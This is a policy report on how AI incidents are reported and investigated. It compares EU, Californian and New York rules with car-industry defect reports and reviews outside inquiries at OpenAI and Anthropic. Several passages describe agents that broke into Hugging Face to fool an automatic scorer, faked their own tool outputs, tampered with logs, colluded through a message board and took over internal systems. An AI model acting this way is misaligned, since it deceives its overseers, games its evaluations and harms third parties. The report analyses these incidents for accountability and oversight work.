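When a lab reports that it has found and fixed a fault, its customers can rarely check, because they have only the lab's account and what they can learn by using the product. Laws in Europe and the United States now require labs to report some incidents to the authorities, and a few labs have let outside researchers examine their records.

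### What the rules require

Most of these laws require much less about causes than a car maker requires of a supplier.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Occurrence cause required? | Non-detection cause required? | Follow-up | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | Likely cause first, root cause in the final report | Not named | Investigation and corrective action | No |
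| EU code of practice (most capable general-purpose models) | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes | In part | Updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | No |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | No | No | The developer may amend its report | Anonymised yearly summary |
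| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours | No | No | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California |
| Supplier's 8D report | A customer's complaint | Set by the customer, often a day for the first page | Yes | Yes | Proof that the correction works | No, the customer alone gets it |
| US safety defect notice | A maker decides that a vehicle has a safety defect | 5 working days | The form has a field for it | No | Quarterly progress reports | Yes |

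The report that the European code asks for comes closest to a supplier's report. Companies that sign the code promise a root cause analysis covering the model's harmful output, the inputs that led to it and any failure of the safety measures. The last item covers much of the non-detection cause, although it fits a failed filter more easily than an evaluation nobody thought to write. The code is voluntary and Meta refused to sign it, so Meta has to show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents. That duty has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

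Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares a Commission reporting template with other proposals and finds that it requires relatively little about causes at first. A provider initially answers "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and gives the definitive root cause in the final report. Before informing the authorities, a provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Under the Act, the article was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so a provider should check whether the duty already applies to its product.

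California's law has been in force since January 2026. It requires a report to give the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether the lab was using the model internally. A lab could therefore comply fully without mentioning causes. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a similar Illinois law starts at the same time, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) calls the Illinois law the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. If those audits cover how a lab handles incidents, they could reveal faults that never qualified for a report.

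In an American safety defect notice, the vehicle maker has to list the main events that led it to recognise the defect, including warranty claims and field reports, with the dates it received them. The list shows outsiders how long the maker had the evidence, though not why the factory's tests missed the defect. AI labs could copy this practice, but none of the AI rules in the table clearly requires such a list.

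### Incidents that nobody has to report

The GPT-4o update, the goblins and the Claude Code faults all fall outside California's definition. The Hugging Face break-in is a closer case. It caused no known death or injury, so only the clause on deception could apply. That clause covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their records during a test designed to measure hacking, not deception. But they were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, and it is debatable whether that increased catastrophic risk.

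Most official definitions also leave out near misses. Sidhu and colleagues point out that other dangerous industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely used system for this. In late May, OpenAI staff observed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, which is the kind of event such a system would record. If someone had been required to report it, the responders in July might have found the report.

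The trigger also affects when the reporting deadline starts to run. An American vehicle maker's five days to report start when it determines that a safety defect exists, which gives a slow company a reason to keep studying the problem. At General Motors, some staff wanted a complete root cause before they announced anything about the ignition switch. It is safer to require a first report before anyone knows the cause and a second that explains it, as the European code does.

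### What public databases record

Anyone who wants to compare incidents at different companies has to rely mainly on public databases. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public and includes events that nearly caused harm. The AIAAIC Repository also accepts submissions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents from news media.

Editors and outside researchers code incident entries under several schemes. One scheme, Goals, Methods, and Failures, records what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical failure was responsible, such as training data that did not resemble the conditions of use. The coder marks each label as "known" or "potential", which is sensible because a journalist writing about a harmful answer rarely knows what was in the training data.

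The causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository records whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. The flattering GPT-4o, the goblins and the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning would probably get the same labels in all three fields. OpenAI traced the first two largely to rewards in training, while the third was a mistake in ordinary software, so the labels would be of very little help in deciding what labs should fix.

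The AI Incident Database hosts both schemes, and a third that classifies harm, because reasonable people may classify an incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of the three to the whole database. Counts of causes from it therefore cover only incidents that someone chose to write about and someone then chose to classify.

The OECD has also proposed 29 criteria for incident reports, which cover causes in more detail. A reporter states whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, can choose categories such as overreliance, misuse and human error, and can describe failures in the data, the model or the system. Reporters will often choose "human error" when a form offers it, though Nexteer does not accept that answer from its suppliers.

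### A model report form

Sidhu and colleagues propose their own form. The reporter files a numbered series of reports, starting with an initial report and adding follow-ups as facts emerge. The reporter marks each date and number as known, estimated or unknown. The first description must cover only what the system observably did, with the instruction "Avoid causal explanations". Car suppliers follow the same rule in D2, where they describe a problem before looking for its cause.

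Suspected causes have a separate part of the form, with a space for text and a list of boxes. They fit the grid of causes fairly well:

| Box on the form | Place in the grid |
|---|---|
| Data issue | Data, occurrence |
| Model issue | Training, occurrence |
| System issue; deployment context; user behaviour | Deployment, occurrence |
| Organisational context; governance or policy gaps | Systemic |
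| External factors; unknown | No fixed place |

The form for initial and follow-up reports has no box for why a problem went undetected. A reporter could mention a failed check in the text or in a field for known safeguards, but the form does not require it.

The dates come closest to filling this gap, because the time between the start of an incident and its detection shows how long the checks failed. But the form has room for only one detection date. For the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI could defensibly have entered any of three dates: late May, when a team saw the forbidden activity; 27 June, when responders traced an alert to the test; or 20 July, when staff connected the test with the break-in. Depending on the choice, a reader would see a detection failure of two months or a much shorter one, and would not learn that there had been three chances to catch the problem. It would help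 to add two questions to the form, on which check should have caught the incident first and what happened when the incident reached that check.

Someone filling in an incident report form can only draw on records that exist. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety policies of eleven AI developers and found that about half described a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents. The others may have such a process without describing it publicly.

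### Reports from beyond the frontier labs

The American state laws apply to developers that train very large models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this is too narrow, because the computing power used in training is a poor guide to what an agent can do with a browser, a bank account and no supervision. They would judge risk instead by a system's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which people use it. As an example of what the training threshold misses, they cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

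Matias and Zhang's argument about open-weight models is harder to answer. When someone downloads a model and runs it on their own machines, the developer receives no logs and may never hear of an incident. Whoever runs the model has the evidence, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, from the model's developer to the business that deploys it.

When a business builds a product on a lab's own servers, both the business and the lab also need to file reports. The business has the prompt, the tools and the complaints, and the lab has the weights and the training records. Automatic monitoring at the lab will not replace reports from everyone else. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of production incidents.

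A wider reporting duty would bring in many poor reports. A small company whose AI assistant sent a false invoice can describe what happened and save the logs, but it cannot tell whether the model's training was at fault. It would make sense to require only the description and the logs from the company, and to require the developer to report causes once several reports describe the same fault. Matias and Zhang also note that there are no standards yet for incident reports or for analysing them, and without standards the authorities would struggle to recognise that two reports describe the same fault.

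### What a full report costs the lab

Matias and Zhang write that New York's law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. They propose making reports cheaper to file and setting strong standards for conflicts of interest. The cost of filing is probably the smallest deterrent to reporting, at least for a large lab.

Legal exposure is a bigger worry. A plaintiff's lawyer would want to quote OpenAI's admission that it made "the wrong call" on GPT-4o, and eight states are now suing the company partly over its models' sycophancy. A lab that expects a lawsuit has good reason to investigate less, or to keep the results in its lawyers' files. American law partly addresses this problem in aviation: it bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash as evidence in lawsuits for damages. A similar rule for AI investigations would protect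 candour but deprive people who had been harmed of useful evidence, so it would be fairer if they could still obtain the underlying facts.

Security also limits what a report can disclose, because an exact account of how an agent got out of a test environment may help someone attack another company. But it does not justify leaving out all technical detail. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares OpenAI's report with the one from Hugging Face, the victim. Hugging Face published specific lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's 37-page report was almost all text, contained no code, and omitted the prompt its researchers had given the agents.

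Of the reasons for withholding information about causes, trade secrecy is the hardest for an outsider to assess. The causes of a training fault lie in the rewards, practice tasks and data, which a lab least wants competitors to see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company does not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The company's answer is to show the material to outside evaluators and let them publish their conclusions. This can work if the evaluators see enough and are free to disagree with the company.

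### METR's proposal

In July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, METR proposed that AI companies record every incident in which an agent seriously departs from what its developers or users intended, and investigate the worst in depth. Outside researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 incidents in its first review of risks from agents inside AI companies, published that May.

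The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes questions about the models' behaviour and its causes. Investigators would ask which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards, how the models' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would also try to trace the behaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs, find out whether it had emerged suddenly, and judge whether the developer's planned corrections would remove the cause.

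This covers the occurrence branch well but the non-detection branch only in part, through the question about safeguards. A full investigation would also need to establish who received which warning and what they did about it.

METR acknowledges that an inquiry of this kind could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner. OpenAI soon agreed to a narrower one.

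### Six days at OpenAI

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out their findings and the terms of their access.

| | METR's proposal | The inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
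| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, over three visits |
| Models | Run every model involved | Could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Transcripts | Complete, or the means to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300, nearly all from 7–13 July |
| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Training | Search the training data, and ideally retrain without parts of it | Out of scope |
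| Planned corrections | Judge whether they address the causes | Out of scope |

The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, and collaboration between agents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the incident. The agreement ruled out examining whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, what else the agents might have been willing to do, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

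In the terms used for car parts, the investigators could describe the defect in great detail and examine one possible cause in deployment, the test. They could not look for a cause in training or examine the non-detection branch, and they did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out. OpenAI is therefore still the only source for the claims that its training had rewarded cheating and that its staff let alerts pass in May, June and July.

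The most serious gap in the evidence was that the investigators could not use the main model, which did most of the hacking. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributes only about 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, but it meant that nobody could restart it from an edited transcript, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, to see which facts would have stopped it.

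The investigators could at least test whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts. On the first two visits they worked with about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search would tend to leave out agents that read the message board and declined to join in. After the investigators pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI searched for the message board's address and supplied the 1,196 transcripts it found, some of which were in the first set. The investigators then took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity. Any outsider who depends on a company for records should run a similar check.

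The investigators could not read all this material themselves, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. At an ordinary reading speed, a person would need about ten days without sleep to read a transcript of 5 million tokens. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change under a harmless description. The AI reader that summarised the change did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second AI reader then suggested that the first had been too harsh.

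The inquiry still produced findings that the public would probably not have had otherwise. The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early press reports had described the break-in as an attempt to steal the test answers, but the investigators found that the agents could already produce those within hours of making contact.

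The investigators also found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the output of their own tools. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have returned the word "REAL", and got back "SPOOFTEST". OpenAI had reported that no attempt at tampering it observed had changed the logs that graders and monitors read. Both statements can be true, because an unaltered log can contain a faked output. An investigator therefore can't assume that everything recorded in an intact log happened. All the faked outputs found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out having missed more convincing ones.

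### Was it independent?

Critics objected that three people and six days were far too few for the inquiry, that the period it covered left out the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's own systems, and that it was unwise to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the evidence because the model had taken part in the attack. Some refused to call the inquiry independent because OpenAI had set the dates it covered, could remove any non-public information, and would decide whether to invite the same people again.

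The investigators accept some of this. They took no payment, but they write that they depend on good relations with AI companies and knew that a harsh report might discourage other labs from inviting outside investigators. This influenced how they drafted and redacted the report, though they stand by their conclusions. They praise OpenAI for answering questions freely and for inviting them back twice to fill gaps in the data, and they call the exercise an excellent precedent.

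Both sides have a point, but the limits on scope did more damage than the redactions. The investigators had agreed a way to tell readers about redactions. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. OpenAI did limit them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private report had more than a hundred, and it removed half of the name one agent had given itself. Readers have to trust the paraphrases, but they can see where those are. They learn nothing about a question that the investigators were not allowed to pursue.

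### METR's agreement with Anthropic

Anthropic offered broader terms for METR's investigation of the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. The agreement runs for eight weeks, but both sides can extend it, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. The wider range of transcripts matters most because it should allow METR to look for a pattern, which OpenAI's terms ruled out.

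METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report have come out since the agreement. They cover the company's assessment of its own risks, not the causes of the incidents, but their terms are useful for comparison. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing.

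By the time of the second review, METR had what Anthropic calls "employee-like access", and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact material, but METR could disclose that it had, and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An evaluator that can publish such a disagreement has some independence, even if the company can still end the arrangement.

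### What each kind of access can establish

Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide investigators by what they can access. White-box investigators have the weights, the training data and the records of how the developer made the model. Grey-box investigators have logs, prompts, tools and retrieved documents, but not the model's internals. Black-box investigators have only the model's inputs and outputs.

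| Question | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common is the fault? | Can measure it across all traffic | Can measure it in one product | Can estimate it for their own prompts |
| Did the prompt, a tool or a server cause it? | Can change each in turn | Can change the parts they control | Can seldom tell |
| Did the data or the rewards cause it? | Can compare checkpoints and retrain | Can compare the model with others | Can build a substitute model, with low confidence in the result |
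| Which version was running? | Can check the file | Have to trust the provider's label | Have to trust the provider's label |

In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's hypothetical case, a financial assistant recommends a fraudulent product. The firm using the assistant has grey-box access, so it can find out whether someone planted a false document among those the assistant consults. The company that made the model can test whether poisoned training data was responsible. A regulator who sees only the harmful answers has to infer the cause, and nobody has a good method yet for stating how uncertain such an inference is. The company that made the model has the best access but also the most to lose from the answer, which is a strong reason to give outsiders more access.

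Real investigators often fall between these groups. At OpenAI, the METR and Redwood team had the agents' unedited reasoning, which few customers see, but could not send the main model any messages. The UK AI Security Institute could run Mythos 5 as often as it liked but had no training records. Anthropic had both kinds of access but found no single root cause. With full access, investigators can test a suspected cause in training, but the results may be inconclusive.

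Investigating the non-detection branch requires access to the company's records and staff. Even with every weight and transcript, an investigator would not know why OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. To find out, they would have to read the alert records and the messages between teams, then interview the staff, preferably without their managers present. A regulator could do most of this without access to the model.

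### What a car maker can demand

A car maker that receives a bad part can demand a full 8D report, including why no check caught the defect, and can send someone to inspect the production line. A supplier normally has to give notice before changing a part or how it is made, and it risks losing its certificate if it fails its audits.

The European Commission can request documents and access to a general-purpose AI model, and fine the company that provides it. A court can order a lab to hand over records, usually long after the harm. Large customers may negotiate terms with a lab in private. But no customer has a general right to be told why a lab failed to detect a problem, and none could have insisted on approving the server changes that made Claude's answers worse in August 2025.

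Car makers have this power partly because they buy in bulk and can switch suppliers. Few of a lab's millions of customers matter much to it individually. Car makers also have a common standard, which labs and their evaluators lack. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies before the science can support it. Companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control.

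That objection is a good one against certifying a model as safe, but much weaker against requiring the kind of report a supplier writes. A lab does not need a mature science of alignment to list the checks a fault passed, date each warning and state who decided to continue. OpenAI voluntarily published much of this for the Hugging Face break-in, and it also voluntarily explained which tests it had lacked for GPT-4o. If another lab's model flatters its users next year and no one can show a serious injury, the lab will not have to tell customers who ask why its tests missed the flattery.
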